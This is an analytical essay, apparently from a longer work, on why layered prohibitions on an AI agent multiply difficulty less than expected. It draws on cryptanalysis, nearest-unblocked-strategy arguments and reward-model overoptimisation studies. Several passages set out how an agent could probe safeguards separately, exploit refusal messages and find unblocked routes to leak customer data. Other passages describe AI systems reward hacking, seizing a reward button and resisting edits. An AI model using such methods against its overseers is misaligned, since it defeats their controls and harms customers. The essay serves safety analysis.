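Refusals often reveal which parts of a plan passed or failed. Suppose the layers check each plan in a fixed order and an error message names the layer that stopped it. The agent keeps the parts that have passed and changes only the part that failed. It meets an average of nine refusals from each of the five layers, so it needs about 46 tries to succeed. If the message lists every layer that blocked the plan, the agent can work on all five parts at once and needs only about 22. A company may accidentally reveal which layer refused, for instance if the file server refuses at once and the second AI model takes several seconds.

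A limit on attempts still helps, but less when the agent can defeat the layers one at a time. If the company shuts the agent down at the tenth refusal, messages that name the layer responsible raise the agent's chance of getting through from about 0.01 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The agent may also be able to test some layers without proposing anything harmful. It can open an old copy of a file to see whether the server blocks it, or copy records within the company until the counter stops it, and neither action looks like an attempted leak.

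Each of the company's bans also happens to apply to a different part of a plan. The file server checks the mark on the file, the outgoing filter checks the route, the counter checks the number of records, and the mail system checks the recipient. Switching from email to a calendar invitation doesn't affect whether the server opens the file.

If every layer instead assessed the plan as a whole, any change would give the plan a fresh one-in-ten chance at each of the five. An error message naming the layer that rejected the plan would then be useless, because a change that got the plan past that layer could make it fail at the other four. The agent would again need 100,000 tries.

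A single layer of this kind doesn't restore much of the protection. Suppose only the second AI model assesses whole plans. The agent gets past the other four layers in about 40 tries and submits the complete plan. Each time the model rejects it, the agent finds a substitute for one part, which takes about ten tries, and resubmits. It needs ten complete plans on average, for a total of about 140 tries.

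### Two keys for little more than the price of one

Cryptographers have worked out attacks and proofs for a closely related question, whether two ciphers in a row are much harder to break than one. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States government adopted in the 1970s, had keys of 56 binary digits, or bits, which allows 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion.

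Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that the Data Encryption Standard's 2⁵⁶ possible keys were too few, because a large machine could try them all. One remedy is to encrypt each message twice, with two independent keys. There are 2¹¹² pairs of keys, and a machine that could try 2⁵⁶ pairs a day would need about 200 trillion years to try them all.

But Diffie and Hellman also found a way to avoid trying the pairs. Merkle (1979), in *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems*, sets out their attack, which requires one message together with its doubly encrypted form:

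1. The attacker encrypts the message with every possible first key and stores the 2⁵⁶ results.
2. He decrypts the scrambled form with every possible second key, which gives another 2⁵⁶ results.
3. He looks for a value that appears in both lists.

The correct keys must produce a match, because encrypting forwards with the first key and decrypting backwards with the second give the same halfway value. A DES value has 64 bits, so about 2¹¹² ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs also match by chance. The attacker eliminates these by testing them on another message, which adds less than one per cent to the work. The total is about 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ steps, twice as many as breaking a single key takes.

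The attacker could work on each key separately, even though nobody told him when he had one right, because the halfway value can be computed from the message and the first key alone, or from the scrambled message and the second key alone. Merkle traced the weakness to the key separating into "two halves which did not interact".

The second key did make the attack more expensive in 1979, because the attacker had to store the first list. Merkle quotes an estimate of $20 million for a machine that could do 2⁵⁶ operations in about a day, and puts the cost of magnetic tape for 2⁵⁶ values at about $60 billion. Diffie and Hellman therefore suggested three independent keys, in case storage became cheaper. The attacker can still meet in the middle, but one side now has to cover two keys, so the work rises to about 2¹¹² steps, which is what one might have expected from two keys.

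In 1978 Walter Tuchman proposed a scheme that needs only two keys. It encrypts with the first key, decrypts with the second and encrypts with the first again. Merkle found a way to search for the two keys separately, even though using the first key at both ends seems to tie them together. The attacker chooses the value after the first step, such as a row of zeros. For each possible first key, he works out which message that key would encrypt to zeros and gets the owner to encrypt that message. He then undoes the last step with the same first key. If that key is right, the result is what the second key produces when it decrypts the zeros, so he can find the second key in a table of these results prepared for every possible second key.

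This again takes about 2⁵⁶ steps and as much storage. It also requires the owner to encrypt about 2⁵⁶ messages of the attacker's choice, so Merkle considered it a sign of weakness and not a practical threat. Merkle and Hellman concluded in *On the security of multiple encryption* (1981) that the three-step scheme is not significantly more secure than double encryption, though both are significantly better than a single key.

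### Two fingerprints for the price of one

A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Programs use fingerprints to detect changes, so it should be very hard to find a collision, which is two different messages with the same fingerprint. Finding one for a good function with 128-bit fingerprints takes about 2⁶⁴ messages, because that many messages form about 2¹²⁷ pairs and each pair has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching.

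If a program attaches the fingerprints from two such functions to each message, an attacker has to find two messages that agree on both. The joint fingerprint has 256 bits, so by the same reasoning this should take 2¹²⁸ messages. Cryptographers generally believed this of independent functions until 2004, when Joux showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that it was wrong for the way most hash functions work. According to eHash, a reference site on hash functions, Don Coppersmith had used the underlying idea in an attack in 1985.

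Most hash functions are iterated, meaning they process a message block by block and carry a running value from each block to the next. Joux's attack requires only one of the two functions to be iterated.

1. From the function's fixed starting value, the attacker looks for two different blocks that lead to the same running value. This takes about 2⁶⁴ steps.
2. From that running value, he looks for another such pair of blocks, again in about 2⁶⁴ steps. By taking one block from each pair, he can build four messages with the same fingerprint.
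3. After 64 pairs, he can build 2⁶⁴ messages that all have the same fingerprint. They have cost him 64 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ steps.
4. He puts these messages through the second function. There are enough of them to expect a collision, and the two messages that collide already agree on the first function.

The whole attack takes about 2⁷⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. This is possible because once two blocks lead to the same running value, the attacker can put either in the message without changing anything the first function does afterwards. He has to find each pair only once, and each new pair doubles the number of messages that give the same result under the first function.

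Statistical independence doesn't prevent the attack. Joux pointed out that it works even if the second function is a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a random value for each new message and is therefore unrelated to any other function. Each additional iterated function multiplies the attacker's work by roughly 128 at most, rather than the usually assumed 2⁶⁴.

In a related task, the total work is roughly the sum of the work for each function. The attacker wants a message that matches a given fingerprint, which takes about 2¹²⁸ tries for each function and should take 2²⁵⁶ for both. He first builds 2¹²⁸ messages that share a running value in the first function, which takes only about 2⁷¹ steps. He then finds a final block that leads from that value to the first function's required fingerprint, in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Finally, he adds that block to the end of each message and tries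 them all on the second function, in another 2¹²⁸ steps. The total is about 2¹²⁹ steps.

An obvious repair is to make the function read the blocks several times in different orders, which Joux's original method could not handle. *Breaking the ICE: Finding Multicollisions in ICE Hash Functions* is about functions of this kind. Joux also examined several published schemes that relied on joined functions or on the difficulty of finding many colliding messages, and was surprised to find that each had some feature that blocked the attack.

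An agent could use the same trick on the company's layers. Suppose it has a plan that gets past the outgoing filter, and it finds 20 details, such as the time of a meeting or the order of the rows, that can each be set in two ways without changing the filter's result. It then has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the plan that pass the filter. If each version has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each of the other four layers, about 100 versions will pass the whole stack.

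### What part of the work buys

Many attackers don't have the computing power to be certain of breaking a cipher, so a second key may protect against them even though it only doubles the work that certainty requires. In *Security Amplification by Composition*, Aiello, Bellare and colleagues (1998) asked how likely an attacker is to break a cipher with a limited number of computations. They assumed an ideal cipher, in which every key scrambles messages in its own random way, and counted the cipher as broken if the attacker could detect any departure from randomness.

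Let τ be the number of computations divided by the number of possible keys. Against a single key, the attacker's chance is at most τ. Aiello and colleagues proved that against two keys it is at most τ², whatever his strategy, and that a meet-in-the-middle attack comes within a small factor of this limit. With 2⁴⁵ computations against 56-bit keys, a second key lowers his maximum chance from one in 2,048 to about one in four million. As τ approaches 1, this benefit disappears. They concluded that security "is not a number, but a function of the resources invested".

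Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, found a similar pattern in a machine. An electric motor sends readings of its position to a controller over three cables, and the controller uses the majority reading. Each cable has its own encryption key. An attacker who wants to make the machine act dangerously has to forge messages on two cables, so he needs two keys. Gashi and colleagues measure his effort by the number of keys he tries.

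His best strategy is to concentrate on one cable until he finds its key, provided that he can tell when a key is right. Every failure rules out one key, so the next try has the best chance on the cable where he has already failed most often. Suppose there are T possible keys for each cable and he can afford t tries, fewer than T. The chance that he finds the first key at try r is 1/T. He then has t − r tries left for the second, and succeeds with probability (t − r)/T. Adding this up over every r from 1 to t gives

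t(t − 1) ÷ 2T² ≈ τ²/2

where τ is again t/T. Dividing his effort equally among the three cables would give him only about τ²/3. The table shows how much effort he needs, with a complete search for one key as the unit.

| Chance of success | Effort for one key | Effort for two keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

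An attacker who needs all s keys in a stack, and can search a fraction τ of one key space, has a chance of about τˢ/s! of finding them, where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. If he can search a fifth of one key space, his chance of finding five keys is about one in 375,000. If he can do 25 times as much work, he is certain to find them all. Gashi and colleagues conclude that a second key greatly strengthens reasonably strong protection but adds very little to weak protection.

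Most prohibitions are weak by this measure. A layer with a miss rate of 0.1 withstands about ten tries, compared with quadrillions for a DES key. Almost any agent can search each layer completely, and for such an agent, extra layers only add to the total number of tries.

The calculation assumes that the keys are independent and that finding one doesn't help with the next. Littlewood and Strigini quote a proposal to call two encryption methods independent if breaking one gives no information that makes the other easier to break. If an attacker can work on the layers separately, this independence guarantees only that his total effort is the sum of what each layer takes. Without it, the total is smaller. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a group of servers with separate passwords, which an attacker has to guess one by one. If he finds a back door that all the servers share, the extra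 servers add almost no work.

Gashi and colleagues also consider components with a fatal flaw that the attacker already knows. Suppose one of the five versions of the encryption equipment on the market has such a flaw. If the designer uses a single version for all three cables, the attacker has a one-in-five chance of being able to read and forge everything. With three different versions, he can't forge a majority, because at most one cable uses the flawed version. But the chance that he can read one of the cables rises to three in five. Diversity is worth having here if a forgery would harm the owner more than twice as much as a loss of secrecy. The company has a similar choice to make, because each safeguard that reads customer records adds another place where somebody could take them.

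### Fresh tests for a single player

Difficulty also provably multiplies in some settings. Suppose a website shows each visitor five distorted images of words and admits only those who read all five correctly. The best available program reads one image correctly 10 per cent of the time. If it reads each image independently, it passes one time in 100,000. However, the program sees all five images together, and some method might do better by using the whole set than by reading the images one by one.

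Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Michael Steiner ruled this out in *Hardness Amplification of Weakly Verifiable Puzzles* (2005). Their theorem covers puzzles whose setter can check an answer even if the solver can't. If no efficient program solves one such puzzle with probability above δ, then none solves k independently drawn puzzles at once with probability noticeably above δᵏ. Results of this kind are called direct-product theorems.

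The proof turns a program that solves whole sets too often into one that solves single puzzles too often. Somebody who wants to solve one puzzle makes four more himself, mixes them in and runs the program on all five. He knows the answers to his own four, so he accepts the program's answer to the remaining puzzle only when it does well on those. If the program solved whole sets more often than δ⁵, this method would solve single puzzles more often than δ, which contradicts the assumption. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner also showed that if even the setter can't check the answers, solving many puzzles may be no harder than solving one.

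The website's protection depends on showing new images after every failure. A program that reads three of the five images correctly gains nothing for its next attempt, so it needs 100,000 attempts on average. If the website kept the same images and marked the correct answers, the program could keep those answers and work on the rest, and the attempts needed for each image would again add rather than multiply.

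### Two players who cooperate

A simple game devised by Uriel Feige shows that fresh tests are not always enough if two players face them together. A referee tosses one coin for Alice and another for Bob, and tells each player only their own result, as a bit that is 0 or 1. Without communicating, each must name one of the two players and state that player's bit. They win if they give the same answer and it is correct.

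Alice and Bob can win half the time. For example, both can always name Alice, who states her bit while Bob guesses it. They can't do better, because whichever player they name, the other has to guess that player's bit. Letting their choice of name depend on the bits doesn't help, since no strategy wins for more than two of the four possible pairs of bits.

Now the referee plays two rounds at once. He tosses new coins for each round, tells Alice both of her bits and Bob both of his, and then asks for both answers. If the difficulty multiplied, they would win both rounds a quarter of the time. In fact they can do so half the time if they agree on this strategy:

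- In round one, both name Alice. Alice states her first bit, and Bob states his own second bit as a guess at hers.
- In round two, both name Bob. Bob states his second bit, and Alice states her own first bit as a guess at his.

Only Alice's first bit and Bob's second bit matter, so there are four equally likely cases to check.

| Alice's first bit | Bob's second bit | Answers in round one | Answers in round two | Result |
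|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Alice 0, Alice 0 | Bob 0, Bob 0 | win both |
| 0 | 1 | Alice 0, Alice 1 | Bob 0, Bob 1 | lose both |
| 1 | 0 | Alice 1, Alice 0 | Bob 1, Bob 0 | lose both |
| 1 | 1 | Alice 1, Alice 1 | Bob 1, Bob 1 | win both |

The players still win each round half the time, but they now win both or neither, even though the coins are independent. The strategy works because Bob uses his bit from round two to answer in round one. If the referee waited for the first answers before tossing the coins for the second round, Bob couldn't do this, and the chance of winning both would fall to a quarter.

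Ran Raz proved in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem* (1998) that such cooperation can slow the fall but can't prevent it. If two players can't win a single round with certainty, their chance of winning all of many rounds played at once shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. The rate depends on how hard one round is and how many answers the players can choose from, and it can be slower than multiplying the single-round chances would suggest. In Feige's game, the players can treat ten rounds as five pairs and have at least a 1 in 32 chance of winning them all, while multiplication would give 1 in 1,024.

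Two AI agents that face separate checks are in a similar position if they can agree on a strategy beforehand. The company could take reassurance from Raz's theorem only if it drew new checks at random for every plan.

### Rules that stay the same

Difficulty multiplies when the searcher can't predict the tests or work on them separately. Written prohibitions usually let the searcher do both. People and agents have to know a rule to follow it, so the company puts its bans in the agent's instructions, and a legislature publishes its statutes. Evelyn Gregory's advisers could compare each step of their scheme with the tax law, so they didn't need to submit a failed plan to find out which provision would stop it.

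The rules also stay the same from one attempt to the next. If the agent discovers in March that the file server opens unmarked copies, it can still use that discovery when it finds a suitable recipient in June. And people tend to write each prohibition about one feature of an action, such as the size of a transfer or the identity of the recipient. That makes each rule easy to apply without knowing the others, but also easy for the agent to satisfy separately.

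Enforcement can make the search harder than the text of the rules suggests. An agent that knows every ban may still not know that the outgoing filter ignores calendar invitations, and it may have to risk a refusal to find out. But it has to find out only once, unless the company keeps such details secret or changes them between attempts. If the company does neither, it should expect a capable agent to need something like 50 or 140 tries rather than 100,000, even if all five layers miss plans independently.

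## Optimising over the plans that every prohibition allows

An agent that knows the limits of every layer can consider all the plans that every prohibition allows and choose the one that best serves its goal. Each prohibition is a constraint that removes some plans, so adding a layer can shrink the set of allowed plans but never enlarge it. How much this protects the company depends on how harmful the agent's best remaining plan is.

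### Why the best allowed plan lies at a corner

Suppose the agent decides each day how many customer addresses (x) and how many payment histories (y) to share with the delivery firm. The company allows at most 100 items a day. It also allows at most 180 points on a sensitivity scale that gives an address one point and a payment history three. The allowed plans are those with

x + y ≤ 100 and x + 3y ≤ 180

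where neither number is negative. The agent tries to be as useful to the firm as it can. The firm values a payment history twice as highly as an address, so the agent maximises x + 2y. On a graph, the allowed plans fill a four-sided area with these corners:

| Addresses | Payment histories | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 140 |
| 0 | 60 | 120 |

The agent can always improve on a plan inside the area by sharing more, until it reaches a limit. It can then move along that limit, for instance by giving up some addresses to share more payment histories, until it reaches the other limit. The best plan, with 60 addresses and 40 payment histories, meets both limits exactly. When the goal and the limits are linear, as they are here, no allowed plan beats the best corner. With d variables, a corner is usually a point where d limits meet.

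Plans drawn at random from the area, each equally likely, have an average value of 83, and about 90 per cent of them stay at least 5 per cent below both limits. Suppose the company set the item limit slightly too high, and harm begins above 95 items. Only about 5 per cent of the randomly drawn plans exceed 95, and those that do exceed it by about two and a half items on average. The best plan exceeds it by five. The agent doesn't need to know about the mistake, because pursuing its goal takes it to the limit wherever the company sets it.

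Random and optimised plans differ less when there are many variables. If limits of this kind on d variables are all 1 per cent too loose, the share of evenly drawn plans that break at least one correct limit is 1 − 0.99ᵈ, which is 2 per cent for two variables and 63 per cent for 100. But accidents seldom spread evenly over everything the rules allow. A clerk who shares ten addresses on an ordinary day stays far below a limit of 100, however many other limits there are.

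The goal also has to push the agent towards the limits. An agent that needs only three addresses to arrange a delivery will share three, so a small error in the limit won't matter. But companies tend to write rules about things people would otherwise have reason to do, so many rules will face this pressure.

A slight change in the goal can move the agent to a different corner. If the firm values a payment history 2.9 times as highly as an address, the best plan is still 60 addresses and 40 histories, but at 3.1 times it is no addresses and 60 histories. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar jump for an agent that chooses among long-run patterns of behaviour. If the reward gives even a little credit for an intermediate step, the best-scoring behaviour may be to stay at that step and never pursue the final goal.

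### The nearest unblocked strategy

A company's natural response to a bad plan is to forbid it. Suppose it decides that 40 payment histories are too many and limits them to 39. The agent's best plan is now 61 addresses and 39 histories, with a value of 139 instead of 140. The new rule has barely changed the agent's behaviour or the value it can achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, turned this pattern into a general argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. When it turns to cocaine, they penalise the other prohibited drugs too. It then plans to invent a new drug, build a separate machine that administers heroin, pay people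 to administer it, and run an advertising campaign for it. After the programmers block these plans, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Eventually it becomes able to resist further edits, and it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

The argument has three main premises:

1. The forbidden plan scored highly on the agent's goal.
2. Similar plans score nearly as well.
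3. The rule doesn't cover all of those similar plans.

If all three are true, the agent's next plan will probably closely resemble the one the company just banned.

The first is plausible for an agent that compared many plans and picked the banned one, but false for accidents. If the agent attached the customer list by mistake, the mistake served no goal, and nothing draws the agent towards a similar mistake after the ban. Patching therefore works much better against random failures than against optimisation.

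Similar plans are more likely to score nearly as well when there are many ways to get the same result. In tic-tac-toe, no other square does what the centre does, so a ban on the centre removes that option. The company's agent, by contrast, has many ways to get the same forty rows to a delivery firm. Arbital limits the argument to rich domains like this one, where nobody can list all the relevant alternatives.

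Whether a rule covers the alternatives depends partly on how well its language fits the harm. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is so complicated that a short chemical description would leave some out. A broader rule, such as a ban on sharing any customer data with anybody, would cover the calendar invitation, but it would also prevent the agent from arranging deliveries.

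The argument gives cause for concern only if the replacement is also harmful, and perhaps 39 payment histories are acceptable. Arbital addresses this by assuming that the designers can't state exactly what they value. In chess they can, because the rules define a win, so a program that finds the best route to a win needs no list of banned moves.

Patches can therefore make a company's record look better without restraining the agent. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get the records to the firm, all equally good for the agent, and successive patches ban 990 of them. An accident that takes one of the 1,000 routes at random now gets through one time in 100, but an agent that knows the rules uses one of the ten routes still allowed.

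Arbital cites human behaviour as evidence. When the law forbids a profitable strategy, people often adopt one that barely complies. Evelyn Gregory's tax scheme fits this description. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote that devised strategies for a naval wargame, is an example among machines. According to a commenter on a later post about the problem, it found a nearby unblocked strategy several times after the rules changed. These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often patches fail, because nobody collects the patches that worked.

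A commenter on the Arbital page accepted most of the reasoning but doubted its predictive value. He did not expect reasonable people to build an AI that maximises a stated goal minus a list of banned methods, because the design looked so unpromising. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected advanced agents would at some point maximise something over a rich set of options, whatever their design. They disagreed about which systems people will build, so the argument still applies if a company gives a capable agent a goal and a list of bans.

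### Learning what the patches were for

Another alignment researcher, Stuart Armstrong, proposed a remedy in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch forbidding it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. The owner could have the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common, instead of adding one for every colour. Armstrong points out that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

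He hoped this could extend much further, so that a robot given rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunken orders might infer that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether any number of examples would be enough, and whether the robot might instead learn to manipulate the person who issues the patches.

The proposal assumes that the agent will prefer the intended generalisation to the others that fit. One commenter thought current learning methods favoured this, because neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every colour nobody has mentioned. The reply was that the unwanted generalisation is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest account of its rewards is that they come from the button, and an agent that believes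 this has a reason to seize the button.

Working out what a rule is for also doesn't make an agent serve that purpose. The company's agent may understand that the bans exist to protect customers and still pursue its own goal within their wording. The purpose has to become part of what the agent tries to achieve, or part of a layer that can stop the agent.

If it becomes a layer, the examples it learned from determine where its gaps are. Patches usually come from incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that learns from them may generalise well about email but badly about anything that looks different. Years later, Armstrong wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post. Somebody asked which ideas he had given up, but he did not answer.

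### How many sampled constraints are enough

Control engineers have a partial answer to Armstrong's question about the number of examples. They often design for conditions they know only roughly, such as variation in a machine's parts. Each possible condition puts a constraint on the design, and there may be infinitely many. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed what became known as the scenario approach. The engineer draws a limited number of constraints at random and finds the best design that meets them. If the sample is large enough, this design will probably meet nearly all the others too.

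Let ε be the share of all constraints that the design may violate, and β the accepted risk that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false. Consider first a plan that somebody fixes before drawing any constraints. If it violates more than a share ε of them, each draw has a chance greater than ε of exposing it. The chance that it passes N draws is therefore less than

(1 − ε)ᴺ

For ε = 1 per cent and β = one in a million, N has to be about 1,400.

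An optimised plan needs more, because the agent chose it to fit the sampled constraints. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) builds on the idea of a support constraint, which is a constraint whose removal would change the best plan. A convex problem (explained below) with d variables has at most d support constraints. In the example with addresses and payment histories, the two limits are the support constraints for the plan at the corner.

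So at most d of the N constraints determine the plan, and the others serve as tests that it has passed. There are many ways to pick d constraints out of N, and each gives some plan another chance to pass the remaining tests by luck. An earlier bound simply added up these chances. Campi and Garatti found the exact sum for the hardest convex problems, which also serves as a bound for all the others:

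Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, for i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i constraints out of N. The sum is the probability of getting fewer than d successes in N trials when each succeeds with probability ε. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the figure for a fixed plan. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient but asks for more constraints than necessary:

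N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

The table shows how many constraints each formula requires for 1 per cent violation at one-in-a-million doubt.

| How the agent chooses the plan | Simple bound | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | – | about 1,400 |
| Best over 10 variables | about 4,800 | about 3,300 |
| Best over 1,000 variables | about 203,000 | about 116,000 |

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to constrain an optimiser. The theorem already assumes that the agent finds the best plan the sampled constraints allow, so more computing power doesn't weaken it. The number of constraints needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and only logarithmically as the accepted doubt shrinks. If a company could draw its rules in this way, a long enough list would keep even a perfect optimiser's violations within the stated share.

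The constraints in the sample must be independent draws from the same source as the constraints that matter, and the company can't draw them that way. Designers write rules about incidents they know, and people with similar backgrounds overlook similar plans. Suppose one in 20 of the constraints that matter is about calendar invitations, and the company's list of incidents never mentions invitations. Even if the company wrote 203,000 rules from that list, the agent's best plan might violate every constraint about invitations.

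Convexity is the other premise. A set of plans is convex if every mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. Upper limits on quantities leave a convex set, but a prohibition on a middle range does not. For example, if the company forbade sharing between 20 and 50 addresses, the agent could share 10 or 60 but not 35. Choices between distinct actions also break convexity, because there is no mixture halfway between an email and a calendar invitation. Stacking prohibitions preserves convexity if each one leaves a convex set, because, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) notes, an intersection of convex sets is convex. But a rule that forbids a described class of actions and allows everything else will often leave a non-convex set even on its own.

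Later work has partly relaxed this premise. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), on planning which power stations to run, notes that convexity is needed only to limit the number of support constraints, so the same result holds if an engineer can limit that number in another way. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) bases its guarantee on the smallest set of sampled constraints that would lead to the same solution. The guarantee weakens as this set grows, and finding the set can be very hard.

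In such problems, a constraint can affect which plan is chosen even if that plan is far from the constraint's limit. The agent's calendar invitation doesn't pass through the email filter, but the agent would have used email if the filter hadn't existed. The samples must still be independent. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the method to controllers built from measured data and also relies on independent sampling and a convex problem.

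Even where the premises hold, a violation rate of 1 per cent is more serious for prohibitions than for machine designs. A machine meets one condition at a time, so a design that fails under 1 per cent of conditions works 99 per cent of the time. The rules a company ought to have written all apply at once, so a plan that breaks one in 100 of them does harm every time the agent carries it out. Reducing the permitted share of broken rules to one in 10,000 would require about 20 million constraints for 1,000 variables by the simple bound, and would still allow some violations.

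### A goal that leaves something out

A missing rule does the most damage when the agent can gain by sacrificing what the rule would have protected. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analysed the corresponding problem for goals. In its model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal for as long as it can.

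Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The robot's goal includes only revenue and engagement. If the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero, the robot might take this path:

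| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designer benefits at first, because revenue and engagement were low and the robot could raise them with little loss of diversity or well-being. If he judged the robot by its early results, he would conclude that its goal was a good one. After the middle stage, each gain in the robot's score does him more harm, through lost diversity and well-being, than good.

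In this version the loss stops at 14.1, because the omitted values can't fall below zero. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or bad. Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result then holds for any incomplete goal that always rewards more of what it mentions, and for any method that eventually maximises the robot's score.

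The theorem concerns omissions from a goal, whereas a stack of prohibitions may have gaps in its rules. The two are related because a rule can set a minimum for an attribute that the agent's goal ignores. If the company forbids the agent to let privacy fall below some level, an agent that gains by sacrificing privacy will reduce it only to that level. So the model gives some support to prohibitions, since minimums for all the omitted attributes would limit the total damage. But the main theorem still applies if even one omitted attribute lacks an adequate minimum.

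The result applies only to agents that resemble the robot. An agent with a modest goal, such as booking one delivery, may stop long before it has sacrificed anything important. An agent also has no reason to lower privacy if doing so frees nothing it can use. The theorem describes what happens in the long run, and the bound for limited optimisation implies that an agent that compares few plans may never get there.

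Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, a goal that values the other attributes correctly can't mislead it. But this requires keeping many things constant that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to replace the goal regularly, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. This helps if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn the robot off at once. Repeated patching can succeed under similar conditions, but in Yudkowsky's story it fails once the AI can resist further edits.

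### The lowest score of five

The experiments closest to an optimiser facing a stack use reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, and the language model may exploit the reward model's errors. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. One defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. An answer then reaches a given score only if every reward model gives it at least that score, so the reward models act like a stack of layers.

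In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. A much larger model stood in for human judgement, both to label the training data and to measure the true quality of the results. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

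With best-of-n sampling, the lowest-score rule showed no overoptimisation even when the system chose among 12,500 answers. Averaging the five scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, using the lowest score reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original model removed it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large and clearly worsened the results.

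This is good evidence that a joint constraint can withstand considerable optimisation. Coste and colleagues explain that the rule works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate a bad answer. But the experiment made that condition easier to meet, because the reversed labels were random and the reward models learned no consistent mistake from them. The large model also defined true quality, so any mistake it shared with the five reward models counted as correct.

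Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used data from human raters and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and size, they trained 25 reward models in five families, with each family sharing the same pretraining (the first long phase of training on general text). The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged under optimisation. When scoring 16 answers, two models from different families gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

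Groups of five from different families worked better than groups from one family, and both usually beat a single model. In one summarisation task, an automatic judge preferred the summaries chosen using a mixed group to those of the original model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for a group from one family and 85.3 per cent for a single model. The lowest-score rule generally did not improve on averaging, although it did slightly better with some of the smaller models.

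Optimisation nevertheless found errors that every member shared. About 8 per cent of the answers that people had rated contained a list, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning against the group's average score, about 50 per cent of the language model's answers contained one. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, where the models rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. No rule for combining the scores could restrain the language model on these points, because the panel's members agreed on them.

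Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models are reasonably diverse near their training data but extend the same patterns in the same way far from it. Optimisation moves answers far from that data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, concludes that accuracy on existing labels isn't enough, because a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimisation leads. A company that tests its layers on last year's incidents has the same problem.

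### Shared errors in later work

Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that combines several specialised parts, reviews some of these attempts. One gives a single network several scoring heads, and another averages the parameters of several reward models. Sharing a network saves computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it also loses some of the diversity that made ensembles useful.

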